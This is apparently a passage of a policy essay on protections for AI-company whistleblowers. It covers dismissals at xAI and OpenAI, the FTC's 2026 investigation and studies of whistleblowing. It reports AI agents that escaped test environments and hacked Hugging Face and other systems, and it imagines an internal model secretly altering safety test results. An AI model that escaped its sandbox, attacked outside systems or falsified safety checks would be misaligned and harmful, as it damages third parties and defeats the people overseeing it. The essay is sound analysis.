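If Kim had written in secret, he would have found it as hard as an anonymous complainant would to prove that his managers knew about the letter. He would have needed his internal reports as well, or some evidence that Ba suspected him of contacting the government.

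Kim was also dismissed before the newer laws could protect him. SB 53 took effect less than four months later. He had moved to the safety team full-time in July 2025, so he would probably have counted as a covered employee, and a model that helps people make biological weapons is a clear example of a catastrophic risk. The law would still not have covered the bias findings. Kim also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid safety tests that EU rules required, until Musk intervened. The AI Office's tool would have been the obvious place to report that, but it opened two months after he lost his job.

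### The three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute arose partly from an accident that July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about the break-in. Korbak was the technical contact at OpenAI for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities. The FTC's 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic also involves METR.

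Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but never specified what he had said or when. Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety groups, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which partly means being able to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing materials and that board members and senior executives knew about the work.

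Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting work and asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. According to the three researchers, IT failed to do so, she accidentally opened a sensitive message, and she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI denied that it had fired the three researchers over safety concerns or for speaking out. It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader wrote that OpenAI strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns, according to NPR's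 *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Outsiders have little basis for choosing between these accounts. OpenAI has given no details of the violations, possibly because they are sensitive or because the evidence is weak. The researchers describe their own conduct favourably, but they confirm that Balesni shared edited materials outside the company and that Wang opened an email she should not have seen. They also acknowledge that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. In that situation, employees can easily break a rule without realising it, which makes it easy for a company to find a violation by someone it wants to dismiss.

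Whoever is right, contact with METR had almost no legal protection. Section 1102.5, SB 53 and trade-secret immunity do not cover disclosures to METR because it is not a government agency. OpenAI had invited METR in, which makes Korbak's position sympathetic, but the invitation protected him only as far as OpenAI's own rules allowed. The federal bill might not have helped, since it mainly covers reports to officials and to people inside the company.

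Some of the researchers' other work was more likely to be protected. SB 53 covers warnings to superiors, and all three worked on safety. If Balesni told executives or board members that a model that could not be monitored would create a specific danger of catastrophe, he could argue that this was a protected report. The researchers' letter does not show that he described the risk in those terms, and OpenAI would answer that it fired him for sharing materials.

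A report to the FTC or California's attorney general would have been legally safer than the conversations with METR. It could have included confidential test results, and OpenAI would have faced a heavy burden of proof if it had fired the author for sending it. But the report would have needed grounds for a complaint. On 12 September Altman had publicly promised outside evaluators more access, and the three feared that OpenAI would retreat from the promise. That fear would not have supported a deception complaint, though evidence that the company never meant to keep the promise might have.

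A report to an agency would have made little difference for Wang, because immunity for trade secrets does not cover unauthorised access to files and OpenAI could have cited the email either way. Her best evidence would have been her requests that IT remove her access, if she or OpenAI still had them.

By his account, Korbak had no wrongdoing to report. He was doing his job by explaining an accident to investigators his employer chose. An agency would have been a poor substitute for METR, which had the records and the expertise to use them. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. A written agreement between OpenAI and METR that stated what staff could share, and barred punishment for sharing it, would have protected Korbak better than any of these laws.

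## The FTC's 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC was already investigating OpenAI when the company dismissed the three researchers in October 2026. The agency had confirmed on 30 September that it was looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the risks their technology poses to consumers. It has since demanded evidence about safety from OpenAI and Anthropic, apparently without an insider asking it to.

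### Demands for documents and testimony

On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand of more than 50 pages. It asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), which relied on a person familiar with the investigation. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026).

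The agency has described its legal theory only in general terms. It is looking for unfair or deceptive acts, and the first reports did not identify any specific conduct, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The list of documents suggests that the FTC has not ruled out either charge, since records of incidents and safeguards bear mainly on unfairness and marketing materials on deception. The nearest precedent is probably data security, where the agency has acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data, according to Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

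The FTC also plans to send demands to outside organisations, including METR, the research group whose contacts with OpenAI staff figured in the October dismissals. METR is more likely to be a witness than a subject of the investigation, because both companies have used it to investigate incidents involving their AI agents, and the FTC can send a demand to anyone who may have relevant information, whether or not it suspects them of anything. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) nevertheless describes METR as a subject.

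On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models. In the filing for its planned stock market debut, it also predicted that it would keep attracting disproportionate government scrutiny. In *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Curi (2026) thought the agency's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm that prediction. The evidence for this is thin, because an FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. But the spokesperson named only Anthropic, and did so on 26 October, when the company was presenting the share sale to investors. The FTC does not normally discuss its targets publicly.

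OpenAI told Axios that it would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Anthropic's clearest public response is its warning about costs and design changes. By early December, the FTC had announced no findings or charges.

### What set it off

Officials mainly attributed the investigation to AI agents that had attacked outside systems. The best-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on the 21st. Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped a test environment and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).

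However, the Hugging Face attack cannot have started the investigation. CBS News reported that the FTC opened it in the summer, and Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that it was under way before OpenAI's disclosure. If both are right, it began in June or the first three weeks of July. According to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a senior official told Reuters that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the attack made the matter more urgent. The official did not say what those concerns were.

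There is no public sign that an insider complaint played a part. The officials who spoke to reporters mentioned none, though they probably would not have disclosed one. An employee's letter could explain why the FTC acted before the attack became public, but so could the agency's study of companion chatbots, for which it had been demanding information from OpenAI since the previous autumn.

After July, the companies themselves disclosed much of what the FTC might otherwise have needed an insider to reveal. But the public record was incomplete. In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential incidents, some previously undisclosed. Many may turn out to be trivial, and an employee who had worked through them could tell the FTC which ones were not.

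The investigation has not visibly changed any product. OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, two days before the FTC confirmed the investigation and more than two weeks before it sent the demands. The company may already have known about the investigation, but it said the model had done badly in safety tests, which is a sufficient reason to shelve it.

Any later change will be hard to attribute to the FTC alone, because states were also taking action. MLex (2026) reported that Alabama and 14 other states with Republican attorneys general asked OpenAI in August to preserve documents, and that Alabama then issued its own subpoena over the Hugging Face attack. Florida asked a court for an injunction in September. On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands, eight states sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

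### The 2023 inquiry into OpenAI

An earlier FTC investigation of OpenAI did come after an outsider complaint. On 30 March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and campaign group in Washington, asked the agency to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of its GPT models. Much of the complaint's evidence came from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which described risks such as bias and false statements.

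By mid-July the FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information, which leaked to the *Washington Post*. The agency asked how OpenAI managed the risks of its models and handled false statements about real people. It also asked about a bug that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details that March. Sam Altman complained about the leak but promised to cooperate.

The complaint may have helped prompt the inquiry, since the demand followed within four months. But the FTC concentrated on reputational harm and the data leak, both of which were in the news, and did not try to stop OpenAI from releasing models. It may well have opened the inquiry without the complaint.

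More than three years later, the FTC has announced no case or settlement. OpenAI has replaced its 2023 models several times, and it had commercial reasons to make the new ones more accurate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the inquiry improved anything. The 2026 investigation has a better chance of producing a case because the agency is starting from attacks that the companies admit took place, but insiders cannot count on a subpoena leading to a lawsuit.

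### How a demand reaches warnings that nobody reported

An insider complaint contains only what one person knows and is willing to send, whereas a civil investigative demand requires the company to search its own records, including the messages of employees who never thought of contacting the government.

Suppose an engineer wrote in an internal channel in May that a test environment had an open route to the internet, and a manager replied that the fix could wait until after the launch. A demand for documents about incidents and safeguards would probably cover that exchange. The company would have to hand it over and certify under oath that it had produced everything required. FTC staff could then question both employees under oath about who else had seen the warning and why the fix had waited, even if the engineer had never complained to the agency.

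Internal documents can shape a whole case. Some of the most damaging language in the FTC's case against Amazon came from documents its staff wrote for each other. The FTC accused the company of tricking people into Prime subscriptions and making them hard to cancel. An internal document described one of the tactics as "misdirection", according to a paper published by the OECD, and the company called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion.

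The FTC would still miss some warnings. If the engineer had written to the company's lawyers for legal advice, the company could probably withhold the message as privileged, although the FTC could still ask about the open route. Devin Kim sent his report on discrimination to xAI's legal department, which may have made it harder for an agency to obtain. The FTC would also get little from a demand where managers have told people not to write things down, as Kelly Stonelake says they did at Meta.

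An insider's letter can be more useful during an investigation than before one. Fifty pages of demands may bring in an enormous number of documents, and staff could easily miss a two-line warning among them. An insider could tell them which thread contains the warning, or that the company had left that thread out. FTC staff would also already be working on the subject, which may not have been true when Shane Jones wrote about Copilot Designer.

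Employees who testify in response to a lawful demand are a little safer than those who volunteer information. A confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse anyone from answering such a demand, so the employer would find it harder to call the testimony a breach. In California, section 1102.5 gives employees who testify in an agency's investigation the same protection as those who report to an agency.

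### Safety promises as evidence

The FTC's request for marketing materials matters because the agency can build a deception case by comparing a company's published claims with its internal records. The FTC should find it fairly easy to prove that a claim mattered to customers, because under its 1983 policy statement on deception it presumes that express claims and claims about safety matter to them.

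This works better when the company's promise is specific. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026). It would be very hard to prove that sentence false. But if a company had told customers that it tests new models only on machines cut off from the internet, the engineer's message about the open route would directly contradict that claim.

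The company might reply that it wrote its safety policies for researchers and officials, and that ordinary customers never read them. That defence would be fair if the customer used a chatbot to plan dinner, but weaker if the company's sales staff had sent the policy to a hospital or bank that was deciding whether to buy.

If the promises in a detailed safety policy can become evidence in a lawsuit, lawyers will advise companies to write vaguer policies and perhaps to disclose fewer incidents. California's SB 53 limits this for the largest developers by requiring them to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. But it does not cover every claim or incident that might interest the FTC, so the agency would depend more on insiders if companies became more cautious about what they publish.

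### The FTC and the White House

Congress gave the FTC five commissioners, allowed no more than three from one party, and limited the president's power to remove them. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners without citing any of the grounds the law allows. That September the Supreme Court let the removal of one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, take effect while it considered her case. By July 2026 the commission was adopting AI policy by a vote of 2–0.

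In practice the agency now works closely with the White House. Ferguson co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which in October announced that AI companies must immediately report and fix security incidents. Presidential instructions also led the FTC to cancel the Rytr order and propose a statement on AI accuracy. An insider's complaint may therefore reach someone powerful quickly if it suits the administration's priorities, but may go nowhere if it doesn't. A company can also more easily portray any case against it as political.

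Ferguson wants to rely on existing laws. At a Reuters event in September, he suggested that leading AI companies were asking for new rules to build "a wall and a moat" against competitors, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026). He also questioned their sincerity because they were also seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. This gives him a reason to pursue the investigation, because a successful case would support his argument that Congress need not write new law.

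The investigation can be reconciled with the Rytr decision, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) treats as an example of the FTC's refusal to hold AI toolmakers broadly liable. OpenAI was itself running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, while Rytr left its customers to decide what to do with the reviews it generated. Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when their instructions to agents in cybersecurity tests result in a real hack.

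### The proposed statement on accuracy

The FTC's main policy proposal on AI concerns ideology more than safety. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the agency to explain how Section 5 applies to AI models, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). The FTC published the draft on 1 July 2026 and allowed a month for comments.

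In its draft, the FTC (2026) argued that users reasonably expect accurate and objective answers because of what companies tell them, explicitly or implicitly, about how well their systems perform. It said a company could therefore be deceiving users if it distorts those answers to pursue an undisclosed ideological aim. Applying the same reasoning to state laws, the agency said Colorado's AI law appeared to push companies into altering their models' output, and that federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Companies could avoid a charge of deception by telling users about the steering repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*.

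The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected on free-speech grounds in a joint comment with other groups. EFF (2026) called the proposal a prior restraint, meaning a limit on speech before it occurs, and argued that it was based on viewpoint. The groups thought the disclosures would make matters worse by compelling companies to speak. They also objected to the idea of deception itself, arguing that language models are not objective representations of truth. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, urged the agency to withdraw the draft and return to its core work of protecting consumers.

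Others had narrower complaints. The think tank TechFreedom had argued in March, before the draft appeared, that Section 5 "preempts no state law" by its terms, and that state consumer laws stand unless they truly conflict with it (*Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments*, 2026). ACT, a trade group for technology companies, supported action against a company that knowingly sells something materially different from what it described, but wanted the government to target "actual harm, not hypothetical risks".

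EFF's objection is convincing for contested political questions, where the FTC would have to decide which answer was accurate before it could say that a company had distorted it. The objection is weaker when a company's own records contradict a specific claim it made, and the FTC hardly needs a new statement for those cases.

The proposal would help some insiders. If Devin Kim is right that xAI gave Grok instructions to counter what Elon Musk saw as political bias, and the company did not disclose them, an employee could report that as undisclosed steering. The proposal would not help an engineer whose company's chatbot persuades patients to stop taking their medication, because nobody there is pursuing an ideology. It might even make lawyers nervous about fixing harmful models. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* describes the draft as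 covering undisclosed "ideological or other objectives", and a model retrained to stop agreeing with delusional users also departs from what those users want. The FTC is unlikely to punish that, but the company would be wise to tell users about the change.

### When the victim is not a customer

To show unfairness, the FTC has to show injury to consumers. Hugging Face is a company, which makes this harder, but the victims need not be customers of the company that harmed them. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's unfairness case against Qchex, a website that let people create and send checks without proving that the bank account was theirs. Fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts, and many of the victims had never dealt with Qchex.

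Developers who keep their models and data on Hugging Face would be in a similar position if the attack exposed their files or passwords. They could not have prevented it. The FTC would still have to show a substantial injury, and OpenAI could argue that testing whether a model can hack is valuable because it protects the public later. The agency would probably answer that OpenAI could have kept that benefit and properly sealed the test environment with little effort or expense.

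The case is weaker when the victim is less like a consumer. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers, but the cost of repairing Hugging Face's servers falls on a sizeable technology company. If an agent broke into a government website and took no data about the public, there might be no consumer injury.

Deception is usually the easier charge, but it is of little use here because Hugging Face's users did not rely on anything OpenAI had told them about its tests. The FTC would have to show that OpenAI had misled its own customers about how it handles dangerous models. The harm to Hugging Face would only be evidence that what OpenAI told those customers was false.

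A public-interest law group sued OpenAI over the break-in on 29 September, accusing it of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice". Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a private suit has to rest on other law. But a ruling could give some idea of how judges react to the unfairness argument.

### Models used only inside a company

Consumer injury is hardest to show when a model has no outside users. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to help build its next one, and an engineer discovers that the unreleased model has been altering safety test results. No customer has used that model or seen an advertisement for it. The FTC could argue that the practice is likely to injure people once the next model is on sale, but it would have to explain how, and a court might find the prediction too speculative.

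EU regulators have run into similar trouble. Bot Mutiny reported that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the agents that hacked outside organisations, and that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies. California's SB 53 is clearer because it requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally and to send summaries to the state. The engineer would probably do better to write to California's attorney general than to the FTC.

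There are good reasons to keep consumer injury as the test for most cases. Congress wrote it into the law after years of argument over whether the FTC was using its authority over unfair practices to ban whatever it thought was bad policy. Without that limit, the FTC could ban AI products because it disliked them. The limit also suits the agency's expertise. Staff at the FTC (2025) wrote that speculation about human extinction was "well beyond" the agency's immediate concerns, and few of them would claim to know how to assess that risk.

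But it is the wrong test for an agent that attacks a company or a government, or for a model that corrupts safety research before any product goes on sale. A rule for those cases should require developers to take reasonable care, regardless of who might be hurt. Ferguson's remark about liability for hacks points toward such a rule, although Section 5 does not contain one. For now, an engineer who wants the FTC to act on the altered test results would have to connect them to consumers. The best chance of doing so would be a published claim that the next model had passed those tests.

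## What studies of whistleblowing show about agencies, employers and the press

Few insiders at AI companies have gone public, and their cases differ too much to generalise from easily. Researchers have studied far more whistleblowers in other industries. They call anyone who reports wrongdoing a whistleblower, whether the report goes to a manager, an agency or a journalist.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

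Beri and Baker (2026) wrote *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* to help governments design an office to receive tips about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they spent 90 minutes to three hours on interviews and news reports, and recorded 58 facts about the person, the organisation and what happened.

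Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organisation and half to someone outside it. By their last report, at least 25 had gone outside. The outside group includes journalists as well as agencies, so these figures can't show whether agencies or journalists got better results.

Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers studied suffered retaliation, depending on whether it occurred in none or all of the cases where the sources were unclear. At least 20 percent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least 13 percent received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of roughly half but helped those of at least 17 percent.

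Beri and Baker make ten recommendations, and their cases support some much better than others. The case for banning retaliation is strong, since most of the 30 suffered it and at least 43 percent had reason to fear it. At least 40 percent also doubted that anyone would act on their report, which supports the advice to give the office enough staff and let people know when it gets results.

The cases are weaker evidence for paying whistleblowers. Only four people used a legal process that could have rewarded them, so Beri and Baker rely mainly on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record. Their argument for anonymous reporting also goes beyond the sample, in which only four people sought anonymity and two of those lost it. They still recommend it, which is reasonable because lists of famous whistleblowers will miss most of the people who stayed anonymous.

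Thirteen of the 30 cases concerned government bodies, and intelligence was the most common industry. Six cases involved safety violations, the category closest to a dangerous AI model, but that is too few to support separate conclusions about safety cases.

### Why public cases mislead

A bigger problem is that Beri and Baker included only people whose reports had some success and whose stories became famous. They acknowledge both limits, which can distort the findings.

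Suppose 100 engineers at AI companies each find a real defect and report it to a manager. The companies fix 60 of the defects, and nobody outside hears about them. Of the other 40 engineers, 20 give up, 16 complain in confidence to an agency and four go to a reporter. The agency gets eight defects fixed, six through private questions to the companies and two through public orders. Four of the eight engineers whose complaints led to no fix then go to the press.

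| What happened | Engineers | Cases the public knows about |
|---|---|---|
| The company fixed the defect after the internal report | 60 | 0 |
| The engineer gave up | 20 | 0 |
| The agency got the defect fixed in private | 6 | 0 |
| The agency issued a public order | 2 | 2 |
| The complaint to the agency achieved nothing | 8 | 4 |
| The engineer went from managers to the press | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 10 |

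A researcher who collects the ten public cases will find that internal reporting failed every time, although it worked for 60 of the 100 engineers. The agency will seem to have succeeded with two of six complaints, when it actually succeeded with eight of 16. The public cases could easily have overstated the agency's success rate instead. If the four disappointed engineers had kept quiet, the researcher would have found only two complaints to the agency, both successful.

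Public cases probably overstate how common retaliation is too, because an engineer who lost her job after complaining has more reason to sue or call a reporter than one whose manager thanked her.

The best-known collection of AI cases has the same problem. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, worked from public sources, so it could not have included a confidential complaint that quietly got a model fixed. It reviewed more than 70 cases in AI and big tech and published 22. In six of them the insider's name is public. All six people tried internal channels before going outside, and the company made some change each time, though that is a low bar which includes the safety updates to Copilot Designer that followed Shane Jones's complaints. In the other 16 cases, anonymous insiders went to journalists.

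### Internal reports that stayed private

Researchers need records that companies normally keep private to learn how often internal reporting works. Stubben and Welch (2020) obtained some for *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for other companies. They analysed nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms, but could not read the text of the reports.

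Firms that received more internal reports later paid less in government fines and faced fewer major lawsuits. In an earlier draft of the research, which covered more than 900 companies, those with hotline use one standard deviation higher (a clearly above-average level) had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). The researchers did not find that greater hotline use was associated with more complaints to regulators.

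Their explanation is that every large company has problems, and managers who hear about them early can fix them before they get expensive. That is plausible, but another possibility is that well-run companies both encourage reports and get sued less. In the draft, firms with weaker corporate governance used their hotlines less, which fits either explanation.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to faulty products. About 55 percent of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8.1 percent concerned workplace safety, and only 0.7 percent concerned accounting. A company can handle harassment complaints well and still have nobody assigned to deal with a fault in a model. Microsoft's security team closed Jones's first report because it did not describe a threat to the company's network.

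### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to identify who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American firms. They drew these cases from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. Exclusions included smaller and foreign companies, dismissed cases and settlements under $3 million. They read about 800 news items on each remaining case.

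Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds. The media exposed 13 percent, regulators outside the financial markets another 13 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24 percent.

They credited whoever started the exposure, who was often not the person the newspapers called the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. Crediting Jones calls for the same caution, because Microsoft had already strengthened a related product after the Taylor Swift pictures when he wrote to the FTC.

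Dyck and colleagues probably underestimate the share of frauds that employees revealed, because they could not always tell whether a reporter or regulator had acted on an employee's secret tip. Still, they explain the employees' role convincingly. Staff learn about a fraud through their ordinary work, while an outsider has to look for it.

Employees in this sample often suffered for speaking up as well. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed. In 45 percent of the employee cases, nobody came forward by name.

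### What insiders add to an investigation

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared SEC and Justice Department cases with and without a whistleblower to test whether an agency with subpoena power needs an insider. Its main source was 934 complaints that employees filed between 2002 and 2010 with OSHA, the labour agency that handles retaliation claims. OSHA had to pass these allegations on to the SEC.

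Estimated penalties for companies were $30.5 million in cases with a whistleblower and $8.7 million in cases without one, according to ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017). Prison sentences averaged about 42 months with a whistleblower and 22 months without. The researchers warned that a few extreme cases could distort these estimates. Regulators also began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved.

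Larger frauds have more witnesses and also bring heavier sentences, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers could not see whether officials had used what employees told OSHA. They also studied only cases that led to enforcement, so the results can't show how often regulators ignore a good tip. Call and colleagues mention the most notorious example, in which Harry Markopolos, an outsider, warned the SEC five times about Bernie Madoff's Ponzi scheme and the agency failed to act in time.

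Only 13 of the 148 whistleblower cases in the sample began with a complaint to OSHA filed before the first known sign of an official inquiry. That is probably an undercount, because some employees in the other 135 cases may have tipped off the SEC earlier and gone to OSHA only after losing their jobs. But the timing suggests that insiders often matter most to an agency that is already investigating, as the FTC now is at OpenAI and Anthropic.

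A complaint may also change a company's behaviour without leading to a penalty. Of these studies, *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) comes closest to measuring whether the problem gets fixed. It compares firms that faced employee allegations with similar firms that did not. Misreporting fell significantly at the firms that faced allegations, and the effect lasted at least two years.

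### Rewards and protection

The US False Claims Act lets a person who exposes fraud against the government collect 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Such fraud is common in healthcare because the government pays so many of the bills. In the sample Dyck and colleagues studied, employees exposed 41 percent of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14 percent of those in all other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for other features of the industry.

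When appeals court decisions made whistleblowing under the Act more lucrative, employees filed more lawsuits and a larger share of the suits settled. The higher settlement rate makes it less likely that the extra suits were mostly frivolous.

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protections against retaliation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led more employees to come forward. Their data end in 2004, so the law had little time to work. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the idea that a ban on retaliation alone will bring in many more reports. Protection may still be worth having for people who would have reported anyway.

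Companies often object that rewards tempt staff to skip internal channels, a question Iwasaki (2025) examines. The hotline records offer slight support for this objection, since accounting complaints became a smaller share of internal reports after 2010, when Congress created the SEC's rewards. But accounting was a tiny category, and most people who go to the SEC seem to try their employer first. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, AIWI founder Karl Koch put that share at more than 70 percent.

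Rewards also bring in many tips that lead nowhere. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in its 2025 fiscal year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. It paid 48 people, according to Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026), while its headcount fell by 17 percent. Payments come years after the tip and only in large cases, so the number of people paid doesn't measure how many tips were useful. But staff have to read every tip, and an FTC reward programme would need staff to do the same.

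### What AI company staff say

Surveys can reach people who never reported anything, who are missing from collections of cases. AIWI surveyed staff at leading AI companies in 2025, and Koch described the early results in the interview. About half of respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge whether a risk was serious. Of all respondents, 55 percent did not know about a whistleblowing policy that their company said it had. None were confident that the government would understand a concern and act on it.

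These figures are only suggestive. Koch did not say how many people answered, and AIWI sent the survey partly through its own network, which may include an unusual number of worried employees. The answers also predate California's SB 53 and the EU's reporting tool, which have given staff a more obvious place to report concerns.

The distrust extends to internal channels. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than being fired. Such retaliation would be hard to prove in court and would probably never appear in a list of cases.

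AIWI has since developed a second, anonymous survey with Coventry University, which may provide better data. It asks staff at six companies about barriers to speaking up and the channels they would use. Because nobody has to name an employer, the survey includes trivial questions that only a real insider is likely to answer correctly. Researchers can't count on help from the companies, one of which sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign aimed at its employees, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

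### From fraud to faulty models

The finding that employees discover problems with little effort should apply to AI at least as well as to fraud, because outsiders often cannot see what an algorithm is doing to them. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes job advertisements on Facebook that employers could show only to men, so women had no way of knowing they had missed them. Some model defects are easier to expose than fraud, however, because anyone with an account can type the same prompt. Reporters could check Jones's examples in an afternoon, so the press may matter more for defects of that kind.

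Financial fraud has a legal definition and usually leaves records. If an accountant sees that her company booked a sale that never happened, she can point to a false entry, a rule against it and an agency that enforces the rule. At least 90 percent of the people in Beri and Baker's sample understood the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing they reported. But an engineer who sees a chatbot encourage a delusion in three test conversations may not know how often it happens, and the company may never have measured it.

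She may not be able to name a broken law either. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any existing law. The penalties that Call and colleagues counted depend on a legal violation, so their results are little guide to what an agency would do with her report.

Public companies also have auditors, who provide a second check on insiders' claims. Lee and Qin found that audit fees were higher at firms whose employees had complained to a regulator, whether or not the complaint had substance. When it did, the auditor was more likely to fault the company's internal controls. AI companies have had little comparable scrutiny. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, wrote that outsiders and even a company's own board often can't tell whether the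 company is following its published safety rules. They proposed voluntary reviews by independent firms. They noted that employees might tell a reviewer things they had not told senior management, but warned that staff might also censor themselves.

Time also matters more with AI models. In the 19 cases where Beri and Baker could date the end of continuing wrongdoing, the wrongdoing had typically lasted about three years. A chatbot could go through several models in that time, and the newest may or may not have the original fault.

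The biggest gap is that hardly any of this research measures repairs. Dyck and colleagues counted exposures, Stubben and Welch counted fines and lawsuits, and Call and colleagues counted penalties and prison terms. None of these measures shows whether a company fixed its product, which it may do with or without being penalized. For AI models, researchers could measure repairs directly by running the same prompts many times on dated versions from before and after a complaint. They would also need to know about complaints that stayed private. Koch suggests that companies publish how many internal reports they received each quarter, how many remain open and how many led to claims of retaliation. He knew of no leading AI company that shared these figures, even with its own staff.
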